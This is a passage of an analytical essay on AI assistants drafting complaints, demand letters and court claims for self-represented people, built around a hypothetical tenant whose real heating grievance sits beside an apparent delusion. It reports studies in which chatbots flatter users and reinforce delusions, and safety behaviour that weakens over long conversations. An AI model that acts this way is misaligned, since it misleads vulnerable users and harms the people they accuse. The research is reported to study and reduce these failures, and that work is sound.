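### Typists, form-fillers and advice clinics

A lawyer can filter claims because a lawyer meets the client, can check the facts and has a licence to lose. An AI assistant signs nothing, owes the court no duty and can't investigate. Product Law Perspective's *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026), written from the defendants' side, complains that no bar association can discipline ChatGPT. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation told Bayles that legal aid lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that". Companies that sell chatbots by monthly subscription have little incentive to make them disappoint users.

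The tenant also can't count on the confidentiality that a lawyer would offer. Bayles reports that in February 2026 a federal judge in New York refused to treat a criminal defendant's chats with Claude as privileged, partly because Claude was not his attorney. Two other judges protected self-represented litigants' chats as preparation for their cases, and one of those judges called chatbots "tools, not persons". So the landlord's lawyers might be able to read what the tenant typed about the vents.

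Comparing the assistant to a typist excuses it the most. Few people would hold a typist responsible for an accusation the tenant dictated, because the typist didn't choose it. An assistant that corrects the tenant's spelling is doing much the same job. But the tenant didn't dictate the "at least eleven occasions" in the earlier demand letter, and an assistant that adds that detail becomes a co-author of the letter.

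A service that only puts customers' answers to set questions into a standard document may still be practising law. In *Janson v. LegalZoom*, a federal court in Missouri let customers pursue that claim against a company whose software prepared legal documents and whose non-lawyer employees copy-edited them. According to Bayles, the judge wrote that using a computer program instead of pen and paper "does not change the essence of the transaction". An assistant does far more than this software did, since it can choose the legal theory and invent the argument. But the company's employees handled each customer's document, which usually doesn't happen with a chatbot.

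An advice clinic is closer to the role an assistant could usefully play. The adviser asks the tenant questions, explains which part of the complaint is strong, helps with that part and says plainly what they won't write. The tenant then signs and files the papers. Lawyers sometimes go further and write a whole filing for someone who presents it as their own work. The American Bar Association accepted this "ghostwriting" in a 2007 ethics opinion, but some federal judges have objected that the filer then gets the generous reading meant for people without legal help. The same objection applies to a polished complaint from an assistant. Unlike an assistant, though, a ghostwriting lawyer can lose their licence, and a clinic can see the tenant in person and phone the landlord.

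An assistant can still apply the lawyer's test and ask what evidence supports each statement. It can warn the tenant that whoever signs a court paper is responsible for its contents.

An assistant differs most from a human drafter in scale. A bad adviser harms their own clients, but an assistant that tends to turn suspicions into allegations will do so in thousands of claims. A tendency to refuse would affect just as many. Nippon argues that Dela Torre, who has no legal training and reports injuries to her hands and elbows, could never have filed so much without ChatGPT. That may well be true, and someone with the same injuries and a sound claim would need the help for the same reason.

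## What unfounded claims cost courts, regulators and the people accused

If the tenant sends the complaint with the thought-reading claim still in it, somebody at the ombudsman's office has to read and answer it. British public bodies have a legal duty to consider complaints properly, verify them and respond meaningfully, as the trade site Local Government Lawyer points out.

Nobody has measured what share of the claims reaching courts and regulators rests on delusions. Researchers and journalists have counted self-represented litigants and claims that look AI-written, though most of the people behind those are presumably not delusional. Their figures still give some idea of how much work a long, fluent and weak claim creates, whatever makes it weak.

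### From intake to appeal

Suppose the assistant has turned two pages of the tenant's notes into a 30-page complaint with 12 numbered allegations. An intake worker checks whether the ombudsman can investigate this landlord and whether the tenant has complained to the landlord first. This takes a few minutes for a short letter about a boiler. But the 30-page complaint also alleges police misconduct, data protection breaches and poisoning, which other bodies handle, so the worker has to decide which parts to keep and tell the tenant where to take the rest.

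A caseworker then has to read the claim. In November 2026 the Guardian reported on an "AI clog" in British public bodies. According to a Chinese summary of the article, 凤凰网's *AI投诉挤爆英国公共机构* (2026), an organisation of local government lawyers says most complaints are now ten times as long as before. The longest known example ran to about 200 pages. The tenfold figure looks like the lawyers' estimate rather than a count.

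The tenant's real grievance, five weeks without heating, might first appear on page 19 of the complaint. Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies* quotes the ICO, the UK's information regulator, on requests for official records that are "very long, repetitive and contain unrelated comments or misdirected demands". Staff often have to ask the sender what they want before they can start. The ICO suggests telling people who use AI to check that the final wording reflects the information they need.

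False citations add another kind of work, because officials have to search for any case they don't recognise, and proving that a case doesn't exist takes longer than finding one that does. The Irish Times (2025) reports that personnel departments and employment tribunals receive long, credible-looking letters whose legal references take hours to sort through. Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* counts more than a dozen lawsuits against employers in which judges had recently warned or punished self-represented plaintiffs over fake or misstated precedents. Officials can't always dismiss a claim because it contains a false citation. If a tenant cites a fake case in a complaint about a broken boiler, the caseworker still has to consider the complaint, because the boiler may really be broken.

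During the inquiry, the caseworker puts the allegations to the landlord, who has to answer each one, and the tenant may then comment on the answers. The decision also has to address all 12 allegations, because any omission gives the tenant a reason to request a review, and the assistant can draft that request as quickly as it drafted the complaint.

### What a polished draft removes

An AI assistant removes the oddities of style that made the petitions of Kraepelin's tailor stand out. Those oddities were never reliable signs of delusion, and they also counted against people who merely write badly, so removing them is fairer in one respect.

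A letter that read like a lawyer's used to mean that somebody had paid a lawyer, who had probably looked at the facts. Education Week (2025) describes a Wyoming school principal who assumed from the tone of a parent's complaint that the parent had hired a lawyer. She now believes that AI wrote the complaint, but the school had already taken on extra work and legal fees.

The content of a claim is usually the clearest sign that it is delusional, and an assistant can remove that sign by rewording the claim. If a tenant asks for something more professional, "they pump gas through the vents to read my thoughts" might become "the landlord has exposed the complainant to an unidentified airborne substance and conducted covert surveillance in cooperation with the police". Because everything in the second version is possible, a caseworker who would have recognised the first as a probable delusion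 might open an inquiry and write to the police for comment. The caseworker would also not see the sentence most likely to make them ask whether the tenant was all right.

In a US court, the same tactful rewriting can make a wholly incredible allegation seem merely unlikely, which makes it harder to dismiss early under the *Denton* test.

### US federal courts

The best figures on volume come from the US federal courts. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) used records of more than 4.5 million civil cases, excluding those brought by prisoners. People without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases for almost two decades, but 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Their cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490, and nearly all the growth came from people suing rather than being sued.

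Shah and Levy also report a 158% rise in docket activity from self-represented cases. A docket is the court's running list of what happens in a case, and every motion, response, order or hearing date adds an entry. The researchers counted the total entries per court in the first 180 days of these cases, and for cases filed in the second quarter of 2025 the total was 158% above the average before AI. Entries per case rose only 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the rest of the increase came from the larger number of cases. The entries also include what opponents and judges did in reply. Entries per case also rose when both sides had lawyers, from 18.2 to 22.5, perhaps because lawyers use AI as well.

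Outcomes changed little after AI arrived. Among self-represented cases that closed within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60% to 63%, settlements rose from roughly 20% to 23%, and outright wins stayed below 1%. Cases also took about as long as before. Dismissals should have risen more if AI had mainly brought in hopeless claims, but cases that take longer than 180 days could still turn out differently.

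The researchers ran a commercial AI-text detector on 200 randomly chosen complaints from each year between 2019 and 2026. It flagged one of the 800 from 2019 to 2022 and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample includes complaints by lawyers and probably underrepresents those by people without lawyers, so 18% is not the share of self-represented litigants who use AI.

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that AI caused the rise. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that they still give AI too much weight as an explanation. It offers other possible causes, including growing household debt and federal agencies that have stopped bringing cases for people who can't afford to sue. Self-representation grew most in areas such as consumer credit and foreclosure, where AI can help most with drafting, but where people short of money also tend to end up in court.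 The response also questions the reliability of the detector, which had not been benchmarked on legal text. The detector flagged one of 800 older complaints, which largely settles the worry about false alarms but doesn't show how much AI text it missed.

Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that Cohen-Sasson flagged as probably AI-written and 53.6% of the others. These figures cover closed cases filed after ChatGPT's release and exclude complaints on standard court forms. The flagged complaints had a median of 6.01 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.40 for the others. Of the flagged complaints, 47.8% ended before the two sides had formally joined issue, compared with 39.0% of the others.

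The flag relies on style, such as even sentence lengths and words common in AI writing, so it will have flagged some human writing and missed some AI drafts. A dismissal doesn't prove that a claim was unfounded, since courts also dismiss cases they have no power to hear and cases the plaintiff has abandoned. The higher dismissal rate among flagged cases is compatible with Shah and Levy's flat outcomes, because only about 17.5% of the closed cases in the comparison were flagged. An extra 7.5 percentage points among those cases would raise the overall dismissal rate by about 1.3 points.

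Cohen-Sasson's data also show that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The early screening for delusional allegations covers only fee-waived cases, so a growing share of self-represented claims is not screened this way.

### Councils and ombudsmen

Outside the US courts, the evidence is broader but much less rigorous. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 cases from 11 jurisdictions in which a public service faced more requests, or more complicated ones, and an official or reputable source attributed this to AI. Because they included only cases where someone had blamed AI, the collection can't show that AI caused the increases. They acknowledge this and make no causal or quantitative claims. Some of the increases began before ChatGPT existed.

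The work seems to come from requests becoming more complex, which happened in 76 of the 84 cases, and more numerous, which happened in 50. In lawsuits before German social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. Schmitz and colleagues describe the effects so far as moderate. They also observe that vexatious litigants used to be rare because every filing took effort, so courts could handle them one at a time, and that AI agents could make them much more common. These litigants would include some people with delusions, but the collection doesn't identify them.

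British reports fit the same pattern. About half the emails to one Labour MP's office now involve AI in some way, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Generated Correspondence Adds to UK Public Bodies’ Workload* (2026). *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* (Thomas, 2026) describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints to Newport City Council in Wales that could obscure important issues. Transport for London received a record 4,769 freedom of information requests in 2025–26, according to 凤凰网, but that was only 5% above the previous peak, a far smaller rise than talk of overwhelmed public bodies suggests.

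Ombudsmen have seen larger increases. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *What are people complaining about?* reports that complaints about English councils and other local authorities rose 33% in a year. *Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, says complaints to the Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 in 2022 to just over 7,000 in 2025. AI is only one possible reason. In *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints about letting agents* (Letting Agent Today, 2026), the head of the Property Ombudsman, a separate body, links its unprecedented demand to a new tenancy law.

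Handling more complaints costs money. The Housing Ombudsman (2026) kept the annual fee it charges landlords frozen until rising complaints made an increase necessary, then raised it from £8.03 to £9.64 per home. It now aims to resolve 80% of cases within 12 months and all of them within 18. A tenant with a sound complaint about five weeks without heating may wait about a year for a finding.

### Why a few more cases can mean much longer waits

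A small rise in work can cause a large rise in delay. Imagine an office that can close 100 cases a week. Cases arrive at random, some take longer than others, and the office deals with them one at a time in order of arrival. In the standard model of such a queue, the average time from arrival to closure, in weeks, is

1 ÷ (cases the office can close per week − cases that arrive per week).

| Cases arriving per week | Average number of open cases | Average time to close a case |
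|---|---|---|
| 80 | 4 | a quarter of a working day |
| 90 | 9 | half a working day |
| 95 | 19 | one working day |
| 99 | 99 | five working days |

The time doubles when arrivals rise from 80 to 90, and doubles again when they reach 95. Cases arrive in bunches, and the office uses its spare capacity to clear them, so halving the spare capacity doubles the time each bunch takes to clear.

Longer complaints have the same effect as more complaints. If 80 cases still arrive each week but each takes 11% longer, the office can close only 90 a week, and the average time doubles, as it did with ten extra cases.

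A few very slow cases lengthen waits even more. Suppose that 5 of the 80 weekly cases take three times as long as the rest, perhaps because the caseworker has to check 12 allegations and a dozen doubtful citations. The total work is then the same as for 90 ordinary cases, but the average time to close a case rises to about 2.6 times its usual length rather than doubling, because everyone behind a slow case, mostly people with ordinary cases, has to wait for it.

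These numbers are invented, and real ombudsmen take months rather than hours because they have to wait for records and replies. An office can also hire staff or handle difficult cases separately. The model shows only that delusional claims can cause delay without being common, if they take much longer than other claims and the office is already nearly full. How much longer they take is unknown. Some could be quick, since a caseworker may need only a minute to recognise that a claim about a gas that reads thoughts is impossible.

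### The people accused

An ombudsman can protect the landlord to some extent by looking at the complaint before passing it on, but nobody screens a demand letter. The landlord may own a single flat and receive a letter accusing them of gassing their tenant with the help of the police and demanding payment within 14 days. If they ignore it, they could be held liable for both a sound claim about the boiler and the absurd one about the gas. If they hire a lawyer, they have to pay the fee even if the tenant goes no further. And if the tenant has sent copies to the neighbours or the landlord's employer, a later finding that nothing happened won't reach everyone who read the accusation.

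Polished drafting makes this harm worse. A rambling letter about thought-reading might worry a landlord, or make them concerned for the tenant. A letter in correct legal form, with dates and numbered paragraphs, gives the landlord reason to think that a lawsuit is coming and that somebody competent believes the story.

A petition for a protective order can do more, and faster. In many US states, a person who fears violence or harassment can ask a judge for a temporary order without the other side present. The judge may have only the petitioner's sworn statement to go on. If it describes a serious and immediate danger, the judge can order the accused person to stay away from the petitioner, and sometimes to leave a shared home or hand over guns, until a hearing, usually a few weeks later. The accused person may first learn of the accusation when an officer delivers the order.

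Courts act this quickly because someone in real danger could be badly hurt while a court investigates, and people with psychosis are in such danger more often than most. If an assistant refused to help with such a petition because one detail sounded strange, it might leave a frightened person with no protection. But filling the gaps in a delusional account with plausible incidents might get an innocent person removed from their home. The judge depends on the statement being the petitioner's own, so an invented date or threat does more damage here than almost anywhere else.

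A stalking lawsuit filed against OpenAI in April 2026 alleges that GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT, helped a man produce clinical-style reports about his former partner. The allegation is not a court finding, and it doesn't establish what the man believed or whether he had any illness. But it describes a risk that was absent from the tenant's case. A report that looks like a clinician's assessment can make its subject seem ill or dangerous to a relative or employer, who has no easy way of knowing that no clinician wrote it. It can also make people less willing to believe the subject's complaints of being stalked.

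If a claim reaches court, the accused person has to pay for a defence even when the claim fails, which is Nippon's grievance against OpenAI. Strom describes a self-represented man who sued over the rights to web addresses such as "a.com" and repeatedly filed duplicate motions and fake citations. He lost and faced a $66,000 award for lawyers' fees, then made more work for the other side by appealing both the dismissal and the award. The case shows how repeated filing burdens the other side, but it isn't evidence about delusions. Nippon and the companies in the web address case can afford lawyers, but the tenant's landlord, or an ex-partner named in a petition, may not be able to.

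### When more claims mean more justice

A rise in complaints may also mean that people who used to suffer in silence are being heard, and English figures give some support to this. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Children’s complaints still dominate Ombudsman casework in 2024-25* reports that complaints were rising and that the ombudsman upheld 83% of its investigations. Many complaints are never investigated, but the figure hardly suggests that councils were mostly facing invented grievances. At the Housing Ombudsman (2025), the share of findings against landlords fell by only two percentage points as complaints grew, and the ombudsman saw encouraging signs that landlords were handling complaints better.

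American data suggest the same, though less clearly. Shah and Levy found that settlements of self-represented cases within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of those plaintiffs must have had a claim worth paying for, although defendants also settle weak cases to get rid of them. Cohen-Sasson points out that if more people file and the share of cases they win stays the same, more people win judgments. Being heard can matter even to those who lose. But Levy said in MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* that it is still "very, very, very rare" for a self-represented litigant to win, and that it is unclear whether people are getting more justice in substance.

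mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that public bodies had been rationing their services through tedium. Fewer people objected to planning applications or wrote to their representatives because it took time and expertise. AI removes that obstacle, and mySociety would rather redesign the systems than put it back. Schmitz and colleagues agree that fees and limits on filing are quick to introduce and usually work, but that they keep out poorer and more vulnerable people first.

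Fees would also be a poor way to screen out delusional complaints, because a tenant who is certain that the police are reading their thoughts may pay almost anything to stop it, while a tenant with only a broken boiler may decide that a £50 fee isn't worth it. Limiting the number of complaints doesn't make a 200-page complaint any shorter. A word limit is more useful for that, and some British bodies have begun to set one or to require fixed templates.

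A better form could help both the tenant and the caseworker. It could ask what is wrong, when it started, what evidence the tenant has and what the landlord should do, and ask separately about immediate danger. The heating and the photographs would appear at the top whatever else the tenant wrote, and a mention of gas under "danger" could prompt a same-day call about carbon monoxide. Early human judgement helps too. Letting Agent Today reports that the Property Ombudsman resolved 54% more cases in 2025 than in 2024 after introducing earlier professional judgement at triage, clearer evidence gathering and stronger quality checks. The figures don't separate the effects of these three changes.

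Some bodies will use AI to read AI-written text. Wiltshire Council is considering using it to summarise long emails and draft first replies. A summary could highlight the boiler mentioned on page 19, but it could also omit the sentence about gas as irrelevant, even though that is the one sentence someone should read the same day.

Large changes of this kind can take years, because they may need new laws and cooperation between agencies. They also wouldn't help a landlord who receives a demand letter.

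## Ways to respond, from full drafting to refusal

An assistant asked to draft a tenant's demand letter can protect the landlord from it, which no ombudsman can do. The assistant could write everything as the tenant asks, with or without a warning in the chat. It could correct only what the tenant has already written, or present the claims as the tenant's beliefs. It could also write only the part supported by evidence, or write nothing and keep talking. Whichever it chooses, the possible gas leak needs attention before the letter is finished.

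### The gas comes first

If the tenant might be breathing carbon monoxide, the assistant should warn them before offering any draft. The NHS advises people who suspect poisoning to stop using the appliance that may be causing it if they can, go outside, get medical advice as soon as possible, and stay out of the building until they have it. In Britain the tenant can report the danger to the National Gas Emergency Service on 0800 111 999, and should call 999 in a medical emergency. The UK government's *Carbon monoxide general information* lists difficulty thinking clearly among the common symptoms, so a poisoned tenant may misjudge the danger.

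The boiler has been off for five weeks, so the assistant should ask what the tenant has been using for warmth. The NHS lists gas and paraffin heaters, gas cookers, and camping stoves used indoors as possible sources of carbon monoxide. The assistant can also ask whether the tenant feels better away from the flat, because people with carbon monoxide poisoning usually improve once they leave the source. The answer won't show for certain whether carbon monoxide is the cause, since someone frightened of the flat may feel better outside it too.

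This advice could sound like confirmation that the landlord is pumping in gas. It is still worth giving because carbon monoxide kills people, and the assistant can make that misreading less likely by naming ordinary causes such as a heater or a blocked flue.

### Drafting as asked, with or without a warning

If the assistant does exactly what the tenant wants, both documents will present the allegation as fact:

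> The landlord, acting with the police, has been pumping gas into my flat through the air vents in order to read my thoughts.

Full drafting respects the tenant's choice of words. It can even be defended in the complaint to the ombudsman, because a caseworker can see at once what kind of claim this is. But the assistant states as fact something it has good reason to think impossible, and the tenant may take that as agreement. The claim may also lead the caseworker to pay less attention to the photographs. In the demand letter, the tenant accuses the landlord of a crime before anyone has checked the accusation.

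An assistant that drafts whatever it is asked to may also miss a delusion that the tenant expresses less openly. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment in which Yeung and colleagues tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional thoughts. The chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the users only implied. A tenant who asks for a paragraph about "covert monitoring through the ventilation" may therefore get it more easily than one who mentions thought-reading.

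The assistant could instead write both documents and explain its doubts in the chat. This helps the tenant make an informed choice, and is enough when the tenant bears most of the risk. If the tenant wants to demand ten years' rent for five cold weeks, the assistant can still write the letter while warning that a court is unlikely to award that much.

A warning does much less for the thought-reading claim. The landlord never sees it, and the tenant gets a confident letter alongside a doubtful chat message. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, reports a similar conflict. A rater noted that GPT-5 had redirected the user and reinforced the delusion in the same sentence, apparently to please the user by repeating their vocabulary. That is one remark about one conversation. The conflict is probably worse with a demand letter, because the tenant keeps the letter and sends it.

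### Correcting the tenant's own text

If the tenant has already written a letter and wants only the spelling fixed, the assistant can correct it without adding any allegations. OpenAI's published rules for its models include a roughly similar exception for text that the user supplies. Fixing only the spelling lets the tenant speak for themselves, and the caseworker still reads the tenant's own words.

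However, requests for correction tend to grow into requests for rewriting. A tenant who first asks the assistant to fix the spelling may then ask it to make the complaint sound professional, and the assistant may change the gas that reads thoughts to "an unidentified airborne substance". The assistant can guard against this by comparing its version with the tenant's. If the new version adds an allegation or hides one, the assistant has done more than correct the draft. The tenant may also have pasted in a draft from another AI system, so the assistant should ask where any suspiciously exact dates came from.

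Even an honest correction of the spelling does little to help anyone else. It leaves the heating complaint where the tenant put it, perhaps on the second page, and the landlord still receives the same accusation.

### Attributed wording

The assistant could present the claim as something the tenant believes:

> I believe that gas is coming into my flat through the air vents, and that the landlord and the police are using it to read my thoughts. Nobody has tested the air.

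If the tenant confirms the last sentence, all of this is true. The tenant can raise the matter, and the ombudsman learns what the accusation rests on. A caseworker may also realise that the tenant is frightened and might need help.

One objection is that attributed wording, such as "I believe", makes a delusion look respectable. Lawyers use similar phrases to make ordinary allegations. In American court papers, "on information and belief" introduces a fact that the person filing doesn't know first-hand, and witnesses in English civil cases sign a statement that they believe their facts are true. A reader used to such documents could easily take "I believe" as a formality.

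The objection is strongest when the drafter also makes the belief sound more reasonable. "The complainant has concerns regarding airborne exposure and possible police involvement" is also attributed wording, but it misleads the reader by leaving out the thought-reading. The passage above is much less open to the objection because it includes the impossible claim and the fact that nobody has tested the air. Attributed wording should therefore be complete and close to the tenant's own words.

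Attributed wording does little to protect the landlord. "I believe you are gassing me, and I want £5,000 within 14 days" is still an accusation and a threat, and in English and American law, adding "I believe" doesn't by itself stop an accusation from being defamatory. Attributed wording is therefore a poor choice for a demand letter, though it suits a complaint to a body that can investigate.

### Drafting the supported grievance and declining the rest

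The assistant could write a full complaint about the heating, with the date it failed, the photographs, the landlord's response and the repair the tenant wants. It would limit the part about gas to what the tenant has observed, which means asking about smells, times and symptoms first. Depending on the answers, the passage might read:

> On 4, 7 and 9 November, between about 10 pm and midnight, I noticed a burning smell near the bedroom vent. Each time I had a headache and felt dizzy, and I felt better after about an hour outside. I have used a paraffin heater since the heating failed. Please send a qualified engineer to check the heating, flues and vents urgently, and give me a copy of the results.

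Every detail in the letter has to come from the tenant. If the tenant has noticed nothing in particular, the letter only requests an inspection. A tenant who gives answers like these should leave the flat and phone for help before doing anything with the letter.

The passage about the smell and the headaches replaces the accusation with a request for a test that could show whether there is a danger, while the "airborne substance" version, which may look similar, keeps the accusation and hides the reason to doubt it.

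Of the six responses, this one serves the most interests. The tenant gets a usable complaint, the caseworker can act on it, and the landlord has to answer only for the heating and the safety check. It also limits the damage when the assistant wrongly suspects a delusion, because people whose hard-to-believe stories are true often have something observable to report. The couple harassed by eBay employees, for example, could have listed the parcels of cockroaches, with dates and photographs, and left the police to find out who had sent them.

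The assistant can still mislead by its choice of true facts. Chandra and colleagues model a sycophant that states only true facts, and compare it to a chatbot that looks up real information but is still trained to win approval. An assistant that searches the tenant's files for useful facts could behave similarly. The assistant should leave out details that only hint at a plot, such as the landlord's visit to a neighbour on the day the heating failed.

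A second objection is that leaving material out deceives the user. If the assistant silently dropped the thought-reading claim, the tenant might sign the complaint without noticing. The assistant would have made a decision that belonged to the tenant and hidden it. If the tenant, who already suspects people of interfering, discovered the omission later, they would have good reason to suspect the assistant too.

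The assistant can avoid this by telling the tenant what it left out and why:

> I've written the complaint about the heating and asked for a gas safety check. I left out the part about the landlord and the police reading your thoughts. I don't know of any gas that can do that, and I think the caseworker would pay less attention to the heating if the complaint included that part. You can add it in your own words if you want.

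If the assistant is open, the tenant may be hurt, start an argument or try another system. If the tenant does add the claim, the caseworker will at least read about the heating first. For the demand letter, the assistant should drop the final sentence, since it has no reason to suggest adding an accusation that nobody will check.

### Declining the document but continuing to talk

Sometimes there is no supported grievance. Suppose the heating works and the tenant wants only a letter accusing the landlord of reading their thoughts. The assistant can decline to write it, explain why, ask how the tenant is coping, and still give the carbon monoxide advice. Declining protects the landlord and avoids giving the tenant a document that may strengthen the belief. But if the assistant has overlooked a real problem, the tenant loses help with it, and even a gentle refusal can feel like abandonment.

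The way the assistant talks to the tenant matters a lot. Mental Health First Aid International's *Psychosis* (2019) is a useful guide because it is written for members of the public, who, like the assistant, can't diagnose or treat anyone. It advises them not to pretend to agree with a delusion, and not to argue or reason with the person about it. They should acknowledge that the experience is real to the person and ask whether the person is afraid. They should avoid the word "psychosis" and not speculate about a diagnosis. The guide also recommends suggesting a visit to a doctor, partly because physical illness can cause such symptoms. That is good advice for a tenant who may be inhaling fumes.

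This advice still lets helpers give their own view. The organisation suggests telling a paranoid person that you don't see any threats. An assistant can likewise say once that it doesn't think a gas can read thoughts, then ask whether the tenant is sleeping and feels safe at home.

Psychiatrists give similar advice. *Addressing Delusions in Women and Men with Delusional Disorder* (González-Rodríguez and Seeman, 2020) recommends asking for the details of a delusion and responding to the emotion rather than the logic. For example, if a patient accuses a nurse of theft, the psychiatrist can sympathise about the missing object without agreeing that the nurse took it. The paper describes arguing about whether the delusion is true as always futile.

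In practice, psychiatrists challenge delusions quite often. Zangrilli, Ducci and colleagues (2014), in *How do psychiatrists address delusions in first meetings in acute care?*, recorded five psychiatrists with 14 newly admitted patients in a Rome hospital. The psychiatrists addressed delusions in 296 passages. In 127 they asked what the patient believed and why, and in 117 they challenged the belief or suggested another explanation.

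Challenges sometimes made the patients defensive. One patient thought other people could hear their thoughts, and the psychiatrist asked how that was possible. The patient didn't know, but suggested it might be because of the stress "they" had caused since childhood. An assistant that asks the tenant how a gas could read thoughts may also get a new theory, which could end up in the next draft. Asking "What did you notice, and when?" is safer, and the assistant needs the answer for the complaint anyway.

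Some experts would go further than asking questions. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, describes psychological treatment as a balance of support and gentle confrontation. A therapist can gently confront a patient after weeks of building trust, and can see how the patient reacts. An assistant that has been talking with the tenant for ten minutes has neither advantage, so its position is closer to a first aider's.

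### How strong the clinical evidence is

Most of this advice rests on experience rather than trials. *Offering mental health first aid to a person experiencing psychosis* (Cottrill, Bond and colleagues, 2021) reports that professionals, carers and people who had experienced psychosis rated 515 statements over three rounds to develop the first aid guidelines. Fifty-nine people completed every round. Each of the 325 statements in the guidelines had the support of at least 80% of the professionals and at least 80% of the other raters. This shows broad agreement, but nobody measured whether the advice works. González-Rodríguez and Seeman likewise concede that clinicians have validated their recommendations only in individual patients and families.

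In the closest experiment, *The Effect of an Educating versus Normalizing Approach on Treatment Motivation*, Lüllmann and Lincoln (2013) asked students without delusions to imagine being certain that someone was persecuting them and tracing their phone and internet connections. A psychology student playing a clinician then either explained that the belief was a symptom of mental illness or sympathised and described similar feelings as common. The 79 students in the analysis were more willing to accept psychological treatment, and any treatment from that clinician, after the sympathetic version. Their willingness to take medication did not differ between the two versions.

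Seven students said the sympathetic clinician made them feel confirmed in their paranoid thoughts. If healthy students who were only pretending could mistake sympathy for agreement, the tenant could too, especially if the sympathy came with a letter containing the accusation.

An assistant also shouldn't expect kind words to remove a delusion. In *Efficacy of an emotion-oriented cognitive behavior therapy for delusions (CBTd-E)* (2026), Mehl, Hautmann and colleagues randomly assigned 94 patients with persistent delusions to 25 therapy sessions or a waiting list. After six months the therapy group worried less and slept better, but its delusions had not improved significantly more than the waiting group's. The estimate was imprecise, so the trial may have been too small to confirm a useful effect. Other therapies, including some that target worry or hasty conclusions, have reduced delusions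 in trials. All of these therapies involve far more than a few lines in a chat. A realistic aim for the chat is to keep the tenant's trust and avoid making things worse.

### Which instructions change a chatbot's replies

Developers can train chatbots to follow advice of this kind. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced unsatisfactory responses in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The company measured this itself, and the figures cover distress in general.

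Aquilina and colleagues tested whether instructions alone could keep models from supporting delusions. They had six models talk to simulated users who became increasingly distressed over 16 turns. Each user with a delusion had a counterpart with the same distress but no delusion. Another model scored how far each reply supported the delusion. In the delusional conversations, GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored above zero in fewer than 5% of turns. The other four models, whose weights anyone can download, did so in 41% to 61% of turns.

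The researchers then tried different instructions on those four models:

| Step before replying | Effect on support for delusions |
|---|---|
| Assess the user's distress | No reduction |
| Assess whether the user has a delusion | Possible reduction, not statistically significant |
| Follow a standing instruction to be careful | Possible reduction, not statistically significant |
| Summarise the conversation | Possibly more support |
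| Assess the delusion, then recommend how to reply | Clear reduction |

The last approach cut the odds of a more delusion-supporting reply by 60%, after allowing for its effect in the matched conversations. The reduction was larger in a repeat analysis with a different model as judge.

The models had no trouble recognising distress, but they seem to have gone wrong by accepting the user's premises. In a subset of the conversations, when a model had accepted those premises for at least four turns in a row, it suggested outside help in 24% of its replies to users with delusions, compared with 60% for the others. This is only a correlation, but it is worrying for drafting, because an assistant that edits an accusation accepts in every round that the accusation belongs in the letter. The result for summaries is also a concern, since an assistant often begins a draft by summarising the user's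 story, though that effect was significant only with the second judge.

The successful approach depends on spotting the delusion, which some models did badly. One missed 80% of delusional messages, and another wrongly flagged 62% of messages from users without delusions. The instructions also listed only three kinds of delusion, about a relationship with an AI, a conscious AI or a divine mission, and the tenant's belief fits none of them.

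Replies that neither confirmed nor denied the delusion, and simply carried on, were scored as partly supporting it. But Mental Health First Aid International recommends neither confirming nor denying delusions, so some of the replies marked down may have been reasonable. The users were also simulated, and none asked for a formal claim. For drafting, the most useful lesson is that general caution may not be enough. The assistant should identify the statement it doubts and have specific instructions for dealing with it.

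### How the document and its target change the answer

The best treatment of the same allegation depends on who will read it first:

| Document | The possible gas leak | The thought-reading and the police |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the ombudsman | State what the tenant observed and request an inspection | Leave out openly; if the tenant insists, add in attributed wording at the end |
| Demand letter to the landlord | Request an inspection without alleging a motive | Decline |
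| Court claim | Include only with evidence, such as a fume test | Decline |
| Petition for a protective order | Include only events the tenant saw, heard or felt | Decline, and add no incidents to fill gaps |

The response should also depend on who is accused. A police force has lawyers and a complaints department, but a landlord with one flat may have neither, and a named neighbour or former partner has even less protection, so the assistant should be most careful about accusations against private individuals. Attributed wording is better suited to a complaint to a body that investigates the police, because testing accusations against officers is that body's job. Even there, the assistant shouldn't help the tenant pick out a particular officer without some evidence that the officer was involved.

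If the tenant seems to be in immediate danger from another person, the assistant should point the tenant to emergency services and to an advocate who can help with a petition that day. It can still record what the tenant reports in the tenant's own words.

### Repeated filings

Suppose the ombudsman orders a repair and compensation, and the tenant asks for help with a third appeal. Persistence alone doesn't show that the tenant is wrong, since ombudsmen make mistakes. The assistant can ask to see the decision and ask what the tenant wants beyond what it granted. If the ombudsman overlooked two weeks without heating, the assistant can write a short appeal about those weeks. If the tenant's only new claim is that the ombudsman is now part of the plot, the assistant should decline and explain why.

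An assistant may become less careful over a long dispute. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that the company's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations because parts of the model's safety training may degrade. OpenAI has since described updates that help ChatGPT notice risks emerging over time and respond by calming the conversation, withholding harmful details or suggesting safer alternatives.

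The assistant would also do better to write each new document from the photographs, the letters and the latest decision than to revise the previous draft, because a revision carries forward earlier exaggerations and may add new ones. If the tenant mentions a court order restricting new claims, the assistant should explain that the tenant needs permission first, and help apply for it only if the tenant has an arguable claim.

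### Drafting compared with sending

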